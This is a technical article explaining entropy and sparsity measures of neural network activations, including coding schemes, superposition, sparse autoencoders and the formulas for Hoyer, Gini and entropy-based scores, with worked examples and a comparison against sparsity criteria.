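# Entropy and Sparsity as Measures of How Concentrated Neural Activations Are

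## Local, sparse and distributed codes

Entropy and sparsity measures describe how unevenly a network spreads its activity over its units while it processes an input. Entropy is low and sparsity is high when a few units carry nearly all the activity, and the reverse holds when all units carry similar shares. Several of the measures come from neuroscience, where researchers apply them to the firing rates of neurons in animals' brains. Researchers who study artificial networks now use them as evidence about how many features of an input a network represents, whether single units have meanings of their own, and how familiar the input is. Whether these inferences are sound depends on how the network encodes its inputs.

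### Activations, neurons and features

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, called the activation vector for that input. (In a language model, each layer produces one such vector for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.) Each entry in the vector is a coordinate. A feed-forward layer computes each coordinate by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call such a coordinate a neuron. The word "unit" refers to both these neurons and cells in a brain.

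Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have another kind of activation vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum, at any depth, of the token's embedding (its initial list of numbers) and the outputs of all earlier layers. Since layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, its coordinates should have no special role. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. That does not hold for neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that the residual stream's coordinates do differ from random directions in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights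 during training.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a picture contains a curve or that a word is plural. The definition is looser than it looks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three candidates: any function of the input whatever, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They write with the last one in mind and concede that it is slightly circular. So a claim about "the number of features" leans on a concept that its users have not pinned down. What they do commit to is a geometry. Each feature $f$ has a direction $W_f$ in the space of activation vectors, and if several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$

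Entropy and sparsity here describe hidden activations, the vectors inside the network. Both terms have other meanings in the same models. In an attention layer, each token takes a weighted average over tokens in the text, and the entropy of those weights describes how many tokens it draws on. The entropy of the model's output describes how uncertain the prediction of the next token is. Weight sparsity is the share of connections set to zero, which does not depend on the input. None of these quantities determines the others. For example, a model can be nearly certain of the next token while its hidden activity is spread evenly over thousands of coordinates.

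### Eight objects in three codes

In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) sorts codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units that are on at any one time.

A local code gives each object its own unit. Eight objects need eight units, and only one is on at a time, so the activity ratio is 1/8. The letter keys of a computer keyboard work like this. A dense distributed code uses about half the units for each object. Three units are enough for eight objects, since three binary digits run from 000 to 111, and on average 1.5 of the three are on. Computers store characters this way. A sparse distributed code is between these two. Each object turns on a small set of units, and the sets overlap. If each set is a pair, five units can represent ten objects.

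| Code | Units for eight objects | Units on per object | Objects that N units can distinguish | Objects the code can hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 8 | 1 | N | unlimited |
| Sparse distributed (pairs) | 5 | 2 | N(N−1)/2 | several |
| Dense distributed (binary) | 3 | 1.5 on average | 2^N | one |

Activating two units out of five is hardly sparse, but the advantage of using pairs is clearer in larger populations. With 1,000 units, pairs can represent 499,500 different objects with only 0.2 per cent of the units on at a time, while a local code can represent only 1,000.

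The example can be used to check Földiák's ratings in the last column of the table. In the local code, two objects turn on two units and are not confused. In the binary code, showing the objects coded 011 and 101 together turns on all three units, which is the code for another object. The code that uses pairs of units falls between these two. If units A and B stand for a cup, and C and D for a shoe, then showing both objects also completes the pairs AC, AD, BC and BD. Some of these may belong to objects that are not there, which Földiák calls "ghost" items. Ghosts become rarer when the network assigns only a small fraction of the available sets of units to objects.

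The codes also differ in what a later unit can compute from them. A unit that takes a weighted sum of a local code and applies a threshold can respond to any chosen subset of the eight objects. The same kind of unit cannot do this with the three binary units. For example, it cannot pick out the objects whose code has an odd number of ones. However, a local code gives no generalisation, because the objects share no units through which learning about one could affect another.

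Földiák and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that a system that has to limit its activity should represent common items with fewer active units than rare ones. In a learning network that Földiák built in 1990, familiar patterns did come to activate fewer units than new ones. But that network used an adjustable threshold to keep activity low. Ordinary language-model training has no such constraint, so the prediction is only a hypothesis for language models.

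The activity ratio does not measure whether the units mean anything, which most users of these measures care about a great deal. Six units could represent eight objects, made up of four shapes in two colours, with one unit for each shape and one for each colour, so that a red square turns on "red" and "square". Alternatively, each object could have its own arbitrary pair of the same six units. Both codes turn on two of the six units for every object, so a sparsity measure returns the same value, but only the shape-and-colour code lets the network treat a new combination sensibly. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses similar coloured shapes to argue that the word "distributed" covers two separate strategies: composition, which represents an object as a combination of independent features, and superposition, in which unrelated items share units so that more of them fit. Olah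 holds that the two compete for the same space, since $m$ binary units can store only about $m$ features if these combine freely, but a number of items exponential in $m$ if they never occur together.

### Counting per input, per unit and per dataset

Sparsity can refer to at least three properties of neural activity. Population sparseness is how few units respond to a given input. Lifetime sparseness, or selectivity, is how few inputs drive a given unit. Dataset-wide usage is the number of different units, or features, that respond across a whole collection of inputs. The example below shows a network of six units and four inputs, with a 1 marking each response.

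| Unit | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Inputs that drive the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Units on** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

Each input turns on two of the six units. Unit A responds to every input, B to E are maximally selective, each responding to only one input, and F is silent. The network therefore uses five units over the dataset. If A and B were instead on for all four inputs and the rest were always off, each input would still turn on two units, but the dataset-wide count would drop from five to two, and neither active unit would be selective.

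The averages are more closely tied. In the table, the average input turns on a third of the units and the average unit responds to a third of the inputs, because both figures are the eight ones divided by the 24 cells. Földiák states this equality as a general rule. Földiák and Endres later narrowed it to on-off units and to measures that are linear in the activity, and it need not hold otherwise. It can fail with only two units. If one produces 10 for every input and the other produces 1, the activity for each input is concentrated in one unit, but each unit responds equally to every input.

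Reilly, Goodwin and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, played 519 mouse calls to mice and recorded 46 cells in the auditory cortex. They measured sparseness with one formula, on a scale from 0 (dense) to 1 (sparse). The median was 0.43 when they measured each cell's responses across all the calls, and 0.63 when they measured the responses of all the cells to each call. They warn that the second figure does not describe the full population, because the cells came from several animals and they kept only the responsive ones. The same caution applies to any population measure, because leaving out silent units makes a code look denser than it is.

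Sparse activity does not necessarily mean that individual units are selective. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) recorded from awake rats with a technique that does not favour highly active cells. At any instant, a sound typically drove fewer than 5 per cent of the cells above 20 spikes per second. Yet the cells that responded to tones often did so over a broad range of frequencies. Overall activity was low because half the cells responded to none of the sounds tested, and many of the responses were brief or weak.

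Dataset-wide usage can also be similar in two populations whose other counts differ. *Target-dependent routing of sensory information in the olfactory system* (Le-Jahns, Sireci and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of cells in the mouse olfactory bulb that project to different areas of the cortex. When tested with eight odours, 74.9 per cent of the cells in one group and 70.2 per cent in the other responded to at least one odour, a difference that was not significant. However, the share of all cell-odour pairs with a response was significantly different, at 38.6 and 28.2 per cent. When the experimenters varied the concentration of the odours instead, the groups differed in lifetime sparseness but showed no detectable difference in population sparseness.

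### Dense in neurons, sparse in features

Counting active units can give a badly wrong estimate of how many features are present if features are directions that don't line up with units. For example, four features in a space of four units could have the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), which looks dense because every unit is equally active. When all four are present at strength 1, the vectors add up to (4, 0, 0, 0), which looks sparse because only one unit is active.

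A rotation would fix this example by giving each feature its own coordinate. No rotation can do this under superposition, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) define as a network representing more features than it has coordinates. In their simplest demonstration, a small network compresses five features into two coordinates and then reconstructs them with a ReLU. When the features are usually present, the trained network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

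Features in superposition interfere with one another. When five features are arranged in a regular pentagon, a feature at strength 1 also produces a reading of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along the other two. A ReLU with a small negative offset removes all of these. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two real ones read 0.19 each. The scheme works only when such coincidences are rare, which is why superposition is worthwhile when features are sparse. Interference is easier to limit in high-dimensional spaces than in the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Each of those directions generally involves many coordinates, so a token with few features can easily have a dense activation vector.

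To count features rather than coordinates, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the basic version used by Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $N$ coordinates into a longer vector $z$ with $D > N$ entries, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $x'$:

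$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i .$$

The dictionary entries are called latents. Latent $i$ has direction $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and activation $z_i$ on that token. Training minimises $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. A larger $\lambda$ pushes more activations to zero.

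The number of active latents therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chose, and latents are only estimates of the network's features. All three counts from the table of units and inputs also apply to latents. Bereska and colleagues use the dataset-wide count. They add up each latent's activation over many samples, compute the entropy of the latents' shares of the total, and convert it into an effective number of features. If each token activated ten latents at equal strength, and 1,000 latents were active equally often over the dataset, that number would be 1,000. If 2,000 latents were active equally often instead, it would be 2,000, even though each token still activated only ten.

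## The measures and how they rank the same vector

Each measure in this section turns one activation vector into one number. The order of the coordinates makes no difference, and neither do their signs, except in one version of kurtosis. The formulas therefore use the magnitudes $a_i = \lvert x_i \rvert$ of the $N$ coordinates, and two ways of totalling them:

$$L_1 = \sum_i a_i, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

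The running example is the vector (4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its $L_1$ norm is 9, its energy is 16 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 25, and its $L_2$ norm is 5. The table gives its score on each measure and the range of possible scores for a non-zero vector of $N$ coordinates.

| Measure | Range | Sparser vectors score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 to N | lower | 4 |
| L0 above a threshold of 1.5 | 0 to N | lower | 3 |
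| Mean absolute value | above 0, no ceiling | lower | 1.125 |
| Treves-Rolls activity | 1/N to 1 | lower | 0.405 |
| Hoyer | 0 to 1 | higher | 0.56 |
| Gini | 0 to 1 − 1/N | higher | 0.625 |
| Top-25% Energy | 0.25 to 1 | higher | 0.80 |
| Kurtosis, uncentred | 1/N to 1 | higher | 0.46 |
| Shannon entropy, from squares | 0 to ln N | lower | 1.00 |
| Effective number, from squares | 1 to N | lower | 2.72 |
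| Participation ratio, from squares | 1 to N | lower | 2.16 |

### Counts and averages

L0 is the number of non-zero coordinates. It suits ReLU layers, which produce many exact zeros, but it is of little use in the residual stream, where almost no coordinate is exactly zero. There, researchers instead count the coordinates above a threshold. In the example, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 give counts of 4, 3 and 1. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object to both versions because plain L0 treats a tiny value like a huge one and the thresholded count is meaningful only if the threshold is well chosen.

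The mean absolute value is $L_1/N$. It doubles if every activation doubles, so it reflects concentration only among vectors with about the same $L_2$. For this reason, *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which studies the last hidden state of language models, uses it as a supplementary measure, and only to compare vectors from the same model, layer and token position.

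### The ratio of L1 to L2

Dividing $L_1$ by $L_2$ removes the dependence on scale. The ratio is 1 when only one coordinate is nonzero and $\sqrt{N}$ when all coordinates are equal. In the example it is 9/5 = 1.8, and the maximum is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$. Two of the most common measures are transformations of this ratio.

The Treves-Rolls activity, named after the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls, is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

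$$A = \frac{(L_1/N)^2}{L_2^2/N} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2 .$$

If every unit is either off or on at a fixed strength, $A$ is the fraction of units that are on, which is Földiák's activity ratio. Many papers report $1 - A$ so that sparser codes score higher. *Effects of Isoflurane Anesthesia on Ensemble Patterns of Ca2+ Activity* (Goltstein, Montijn and Pennartz, 2015) uses this formula for neurons in mouse visual cortex, both for population sparseness and for lifetime sparseness over eight directions of motion. With eight directions, $1 - A$ cannot exceed 0.875. Dividing by that maximum raises the upper limit to 1 and would move the example from 0.595 to 0.68. Published sparseness values are therefore hard to compare without knowing which version each paper used.

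The other measure comes from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, who wanted a score of exactly 0 for equal coordinates and exactly 1 for a single active one:

$$\text{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1} = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(1-\sqrt{A})}{\sqrt{N}-1}.$$

The right-hand form shows that Hoyer depends only on $A$ and $N$. The two measures always rank vectors of the same length in the same order, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

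Neither measure counts zeros. In a worked example in SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure*, the vector (0.9948, 0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02) scores 0.87 although none of its six coordinates is zero. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) says that Hoyer's measure arguably captures skewness rather than sparsity, but uses it because it doesn't depend on scale. A vector of zeros has no Hoyer value, because the formula divides by $L_2$, which is zero. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that intuition doesn't settle this case either, since the vector is sparse judged by its number of important coordinates but dense judged by how evenly its energy is spread.

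### The Gini index

Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. To compute it, sort the magnitudes from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(N)}$, and weight each by its rank:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} (2k - N - 1)\, a_{(k)}}{N L_1}.$$

With eight coordinates the weights are −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. In the example, the four zeros take the negative weights, which leaves (1·1 + 3·2 + 5·2 + 7·4)/(8·9) = 45/72 = 0.625. Hurley and Rickard write the formula differently, but it gives the same number.

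*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) uses a different normalisation, in effect dividing by $N+1$ instead of $N$, which gives 0.556. The difference approaches zero as vectors get longer.

### Shares of the energy

Top-k Energy, the main measure of Jin and colleagues, is the share of $\sum a_i^2$ that comes from the largest $k$ per cent of coordinates. The vector has eight coordinates, so the top 25 per cent is two of them, and their share is (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80. When all coordinates are equal, Top-k Energy equals $k$ per cent, so a value of 0.3 would indicate strong concentration for the top 5 per cent and almost none for the top 25 per cent.

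Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. Hurley and Rickard use the version

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{\sum_i a_i^4}{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 289/625 = 0.46 in the example. Pastor and colleagues multiply it by $N$, which gives 3.70. The usual definition in statistics first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which gives 2.74 and makes the result depend on their signs. For on-off units, $\kappa_4$ is one divided by the number of active units, and this makes it a poor gauge over most of its range. If a layer has 1,000 units, turning off 500 of them raises $\kappa_4$ only from 0.001 to 0.002. Hurley and Rickard saw this in a simulation, where $\kappa_4$ barely moved until nearly all the coordinates were zero.

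### Entropy and effective numbers

Entropy needs shares that add up to 1. The shares can come from squares, $p_i = a_i^2/L_2^2$, or from absolute values, $p_i = a_i/L_1$. Shannon entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i ,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. The squared shares in the example are 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, and their entropy is 1.00. With logarithms to base 2 the same entropy is 1.44 bits.

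The exponential $e^H$ is easier to interpret than $H$, and its value is the same in any base, provided the exponential and the logarithm use the same one. If $m$ coordinates are equally active and the rest are zero, $e^H = m$. The example's effective number of 2.72 therefore means that its energy is as spread out as if 2.72 coordinates shared it equally. Jin and colleagues divide this number by $N$, which gives 0.34, and call the result "effective rank". Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a different quantity, computed from the spectrum of a matrix of many activation vectors.

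The participation ratio answers the same question with a different average:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Ecologists know both numbers well, because they use them to count species. *measuring diversity* (2011) derives the general idea from concentration. If $p_i$ is the share of species $i$ in a community, and species have nothing in common with each other, then the typical individual belongs to a species whose share is $\sum_i p_i \cdot p_i$, and diversity is one divided by that. This is the participation ratio. But the plain average is only one of many possible averages, and each of the others gives its own measure of diversity. Together they form the family of Hill numbers:

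$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The order $q$ sets how much weight the large shares receive. At $q = 0$ every non-zero share counts equally, so $D_0$ is L0. As $q$ approaches 1, $D_q$ approaches $e^H$. At $q = 2$, $D_q$ is the participation ratio, and as $q$ grows without limit, $D_q$ approaches a value that depends only on the largest share. $D_q$ never increases with $q$, so the participation ratio never exceeds $e^H$ for the same shares.

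| Order | Name | From squares | From absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | L0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Exponential of entropy | 2.72 | 3.57 |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 2.16 | 3.24 |
| ∞ | One divided by the largest share | 1.56 | 2.25 |

Most of the other measures can also be derived from this table. The participation ratio from absolute values is $(L_1/L_2)^2 = 3.24$, and dividing it by $N = 8$ gives the Treves-Rolls activity of 0.405. The participation ratio from squares is $1/\kappa_4$. The largest coordinate's share of the energy is 1/1.56, or 0.64. The Gini index is the main exception because it depends on ranks.

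### Squares or absolute values

Squaring enlarges the differences between coordinates. The largest coordinate of the example has 44 per cent of the total magnitude but 64 per cent of the energy, and the effective number is 31 per cent higher when computed from absolute values than from squares. Jin and colleagues square the coordinates of a hidden state, while Bereska and colleagues use plain activations to estimate the effective number of features from a sparse autoencoder. Readers cannot reproduce a reported "entropy of the activations" unless the paper says whether the shares come from absolute values or squares.

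The choice between absolute values and squares can reverse a ranking as well as shift the scores, so even comparisons within one paper are not safe. Consider a "spike" vector, (5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and a "four-equal" vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). With absolute values, the spike vector has an effective number of 6.14 and the four-equal vector has 4, so the four-equal vector is sparser. With squares, the spike vector drops to 2.59 while the other stays at 4, so the spike vector is sparser. Neither ranking is wrong. They differ because squaring reduces the weight of the spike vector's seven small coordinates, leaving 78 per cent of the energy in the largest one.

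### Six criteria for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard compiled six criteria for judging which of the many available formulas behave as a sparsity measure should. Four of the criteria come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on inequality. The list below treats each coordinate as a person and its magnitude as that person's wealth.

- **Robin Hood:** taking from a richer person and giving to a poorer one, without reversing their order, lowers sparsity.
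- **Scaling:** multiplying everyone's wealth by the same factor changes nothing.
- **Rising Tide:** giving everyone the same amount lowers sparsity, unless all were equal to begin with.
- **Cloning:** joining the population to an identical copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one person is rich enough, making that person richer still raises sparsity.
- **Babies:** adding a person with no wealth raises sparsity.

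The running example shows how Hoyer and Gini respond. They start at 0.56 and 0.625.

| Criterion | Change to the example | Required | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move 1 from the 4 to a 0 | fall | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Scaling | double every coordinate | no change | 0.56 | 0.625 |
| Rising Tide | add 1 to every coordinate | fall | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Cloning | write the vector twice | no change | 0.48 | 0.625 |
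| Bill Gates | raise the 4 to 20 | rise | 0.87 | 0.785 |
| Babies | append one 0 | rise | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The criteria overlap. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. Taking the same small fraction of wealth from everyone except the richest person and giving it to that person reverses Robin Hood steps, so sparsity rises. Scaling the whole vector up until the others have their original wealth leaves sparsity unchanged. The result differs from the original vector only in that the richest person is richer. A similar argument shows that Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together imply Babies. If we clone a vector of $N$ coordinates to make $N+1$ copies, then share all of one copy's wealth among the others in proportion to what they have, rescaling leaves $N$ copies of the original and $N$ zeros. This is the original with one zero appended,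 cloned $N$ times.

The formula shows why Gini passes. A Robin Hood transfer moves magnitude from a coordinate with a higher weight to one with a lower weight and leaves $L_1$ unchanged, so the index falls. Scaling cancels between the numerator and the denominator. A rising tide increases only the denominator, because the weights sum to zero. In the example, the denominator rises from 72 to 136 while the numerator stays at 45. Cloning changes nothing because the index depends on each coordinate's relative position in the ranking. The remaining two criteria follow from the theorems.

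### How fifteen measures fared

Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures, after negating most of those that decrease as sparsity increases. Their results follow, where $c$ is the magnitude of a coordinate.

| Measure | Criteria it satisfies |
|---|---|
| Gini | all six |
| Hoyer | all except Cloning |
| L2/L1 | Robin Hood, Scaling, Bill Gates |
| Kurtosis κ₄ | Scaling, Rising Tide, Bill Gates |
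| Width of the narrowest band that holds a set share of the coordinates | Scaling, Cloning, Bill Gates |
| Number of zeros | Scaling, Babies |
| Lp norm with p below 1, negated | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| Sum of tanh of the scaled coordinates, negated | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| Gaussian entropy, −Σ log c² | Robin Hood, Rising Tide |
| Number of coordinates at or below a threshold | Babies |
| L1, negated | Rising Tide |
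| −Σ log(1 + c²) | Rising Tide |
| Sum of negative powers, negated | Bill Gates |
| Shannon entropy | none |
| Shannon entropy without normalised shares | none |

In the journal version, Hurley and Rickard (2009) report that two measures satisfy all six criteria, Gini and the pq-mean, though papers still repeat the earlier result that only Gini does. The pq-mean is the negative of a generalised mean of order $p \le 1$ divided by one of order $q > 1$. For $p = 1$ and $q = 2$ it equals $-\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ is the Treves-Rolls activity, so $1 - A$ also satisfies all six. Tamamitsu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Gini index and Tamura coefficient for holographic autofocusing*, use the same reasoning for the Tamura coefficient, which is the square root of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean and is also a function of $A$.

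The PQ Index that Diao and colleagues propose for pruning networks is one plus the pq-mean, so it belongs to this group too. With $p = 1$ and $q = 2$, the example vector's index is $1 - \sqrt{0.405} = 0.36$. This is well below the vector's Gini value, consistent with a theorem in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) that this version of the index never exceeds Gini.

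Hoyer fails Cloning because of the $\sqrt{N}$ terms that scale its range to exactly 1. Hurley and Rickard call the criterion arguable for some applications, and *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls it not crucial. For most activation vectors the effect is tiny. Cloning took the eight-coordinate example from 0.56 to 0.48, but a vector of 4,096 coordinates with the same $A$ would lose less than half a per cent of its score when cloned. The failure would matter when comparing one neuron's selectivity over eight stimuli with another's over sixteen.

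The table cannot be right to give Hoyer and L2/L1 different verdicts on Rising Tide, because Hoyer rises exactly when L2/L1 does for vectors with the same number of coordinates. In Hurley and Rickard's own test case, adding 0.5 to each coordinate of (1, 3, 5) lowers L2/L1 from 0.657 to 0.637, as the criterion requires. Pastor and colleagues say they corrected some of the proofs.

### Does entropy really fail everything?

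Failing all six criteria looks like a good reason to stop using entropy on activations. The formula that Hurley and Rickard print is

$$H_S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i^2, \qquad p_i = a_i^2 / L_2^2 .$$

Since $\log p^2 = 2\log p$, this is twice the entropy that Jin and colleagues compute. It gives 2.00 for the example instead of 1.00, which changes the exponential from 2.72 to 7.40 but cannot change a ranking. The main problem is that Hurley and Rickard did not negate this measure, so it rises when activity spreads out and moves the wrong way in their test cases for Robin Hood, Rising Tide and Bill Gates. The failure on Scaling is inconsistent with the printed formula, because their counterexample compares (0, 1, 3, 5) with (0, 2, 6, 10), which have identical shares.

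With the sign corrected and shares taken from absolute values, entropy satisfies every criterion except Cloning and Babies. It fails those two because the effective number is an absolute count. Pastor and colleagues give the example of (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which both have half their coordinates active. A relative measure such as Gini gives them the same score, but their effective numbers are 1 and 2. Pastor and colleagues say that Shannon entropy passes Cloning, but they interpret cloning as more observations of the same set of events. In an activation vector, each coordinate is a separate event, so cloning doubles the number of events.

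Subtracting entropy from its maximum, $\ln N - H$, makes it a relative measure and fixes both failures. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring*, tested this version, which engineers call negative entropy, and found that it satisfies Robin Hood, Scaling, Rising Tide and Cloning. Their text and table disagree about Bill Gates and Babies, but the measure satisfies both, because Hurley and Rickard's two theorems show that they follow from the criteria it already satisfies. Dividing the effective number by $N$, as Jin and colleagues do, has the same effect.

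However, taking shares from squares brings back a failure on Robin Hood. Moving 1 from the 4 to the 0 in (10, 4, 0) gives (10, 3, 1). The total magnitude is still 14, but the energy drops from 116 to 110, so the unchanged 10 holds a larger share of it. The effective number from squares falls from 1.49 to 1.40, as if the vector had become sparser, while the effective number from absolute values rises from 1.82 to 2.14, as it should. Kurtosis and Top-k Energy fail in the same way, with the largest coordinate's share of the energy rising from 0.86 to 0.91. This problem does not arise for Cao and colleagues because the entries of their vectors are already energies, so a transfer leaves the total energy unchanged. A measure based on squares can therefore pass Robin Hood if "wealth" means energy and fail it if "wealth" means magnitude. Hurley and Rickard treat wealth and energy as interchangeable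 in their discussion, but their formal criterion transfers magnitude.

### Vectors that the measures rank in opposite orders

Two measures that pass the criteria can still disagree. The next table compares the spike and four-equal vectors from above with a "six-equal" vector, (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0).

| Measure | Spike | Four-equal | Six-equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoyer | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Gini | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
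| Effective number, absolute values | 6.14 | 4 | 6 |
| Effective number, squares | 2.59 | 4 | 6 |
| Top-25% Energy | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Top-50% Energy | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Hoyer ranks the four-equal vector as sparser than the spike vector. Top-25% Energy ranks them the other way round, but Top-50% Energy gives the same order as Hoyer. Reporting Top-k Energy at several values of $k$ therefore checks whether a ranking depends on $k$. Jin and colleagues do this, though their main results use only the top 5 and 10 per cent.

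Entropy and Gini rank the spike and six-equal vectors in opposite orders, even when entropy is computed from absolute values. Gini ranks the spike vector as sparser, at 0.29 against 0.25. Entropy ranks it as less sparse, because its effective number is 6.14 against 6 for the six-equal vector. Entropy is very sensitive to the difference between a small share and zero, and the six-equal vector has two zero coordinates while the spike vector has none.

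Comparing two vectors' running shares of $L_1$ shows whether such a conflict is possible. These are the shares held by a vector's largest coordinate, by its largest two, and so on. If two vectors have the same length and one has an equal or larger share at every step, then every measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling and ignores the order of the coordinates ranks that vector as at least as sparse as the other. The four-equal vector meets this condition against the six-equal one, and every row of the table is consistent with this ranking. The spike vector has a larger share than the four-equal vector at the first step, 0.42 to 0.25, but a smaller one at the third, 0.58 to 0.75. When the running shares cross like this, the ranking depends on which part of the vector a measure weights most.

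To focus a hologram by computer, Tamamitsu and colleagues reconstructed the image at many distances and picked the one at which its edges were sparsest, as measured by either Gini or the Tamura coefficient. On dense tissue the two measures gave almost identical results. On an isolated parasite cyst, both found the focus in a tight crop of about 400 pixels, but in a crop of about 10,000 pixels, most of them background, only the Tamura coefficient did. Gini failed because it weights a pixel by its rank, and in the larger crop every pixel brighter than a fifth of the maximum ranked in about the top 1 per cent, so all of them received nearly the same weight. The Tamura coefficient avoids this by weighting each pixel by its value.

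Suppose an activation vector has 4,000 coordinates, of which ten are equally active and the rest are zero. If nine of the ten also drop to zero, the effective number of active coordinates falls from 10 to 1, but the Gini index only rises from 0.9975 to 0.99975.

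## What rescaling and rotation do to the measures

Two networks can produce the same outputs and still score differently on nearly every measure defined above. In some layers, each neuron's activations can be rescaled without changing the network's outputs, because the weights that follow can be adjusted to compensate. The coordinate axes of the residual stream can be rotated in the same way. A concentration score therefore depends partly on which scales and axes training happened to produce.

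### The length of the whole vector

Ratio measures such as Hoyer and the effective number ignore a vector's length, while the mean absolute value and counts above a fixed threshold depend on it. Whether length matters to the model depends on how the vector is used. In most recent language models, each layer first applies RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by the root mean square of its coordinates, so a vector and its double give the rest of the layer the same input. After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the output weights remain, so the two vectors also give the same prediction. If hard inputs have a lower mean absolute value than easy ones, their vectors may therefore be shorter rather than more concentrated. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) argues that a measure of unusually large coordinates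 should not depend on activation scale, because the harm these coordinates do in low-precision arithmetic comes from their size relative to the rest.

The length of the activation vector carries information in a feed-forward layer. If every neuron is twice as active, the layer adds twice as much to the residual stream, but ratio measures stay the same.

### The scale of a single neuron

For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x/c) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)/c$. Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 4 therefore divides its activation by 4 on every input, and multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 restores its effect on the next layer. This changes the measures without changing the network's outputs. The table shows the results of rescaling the example's first neuron this way, and then of the reverse rescaling.

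| Measure | Original (4, 2, 2, 1, …) | First neuron ÷ 4 | First neuron × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Effective number, from squares | 2.72 | 3.30 | 1.20 |
| Participation ratio, from squares | 2.16 | 2.94 | 1.07 |
| Hoyer | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Gini | 0.625 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Top-25% Energy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

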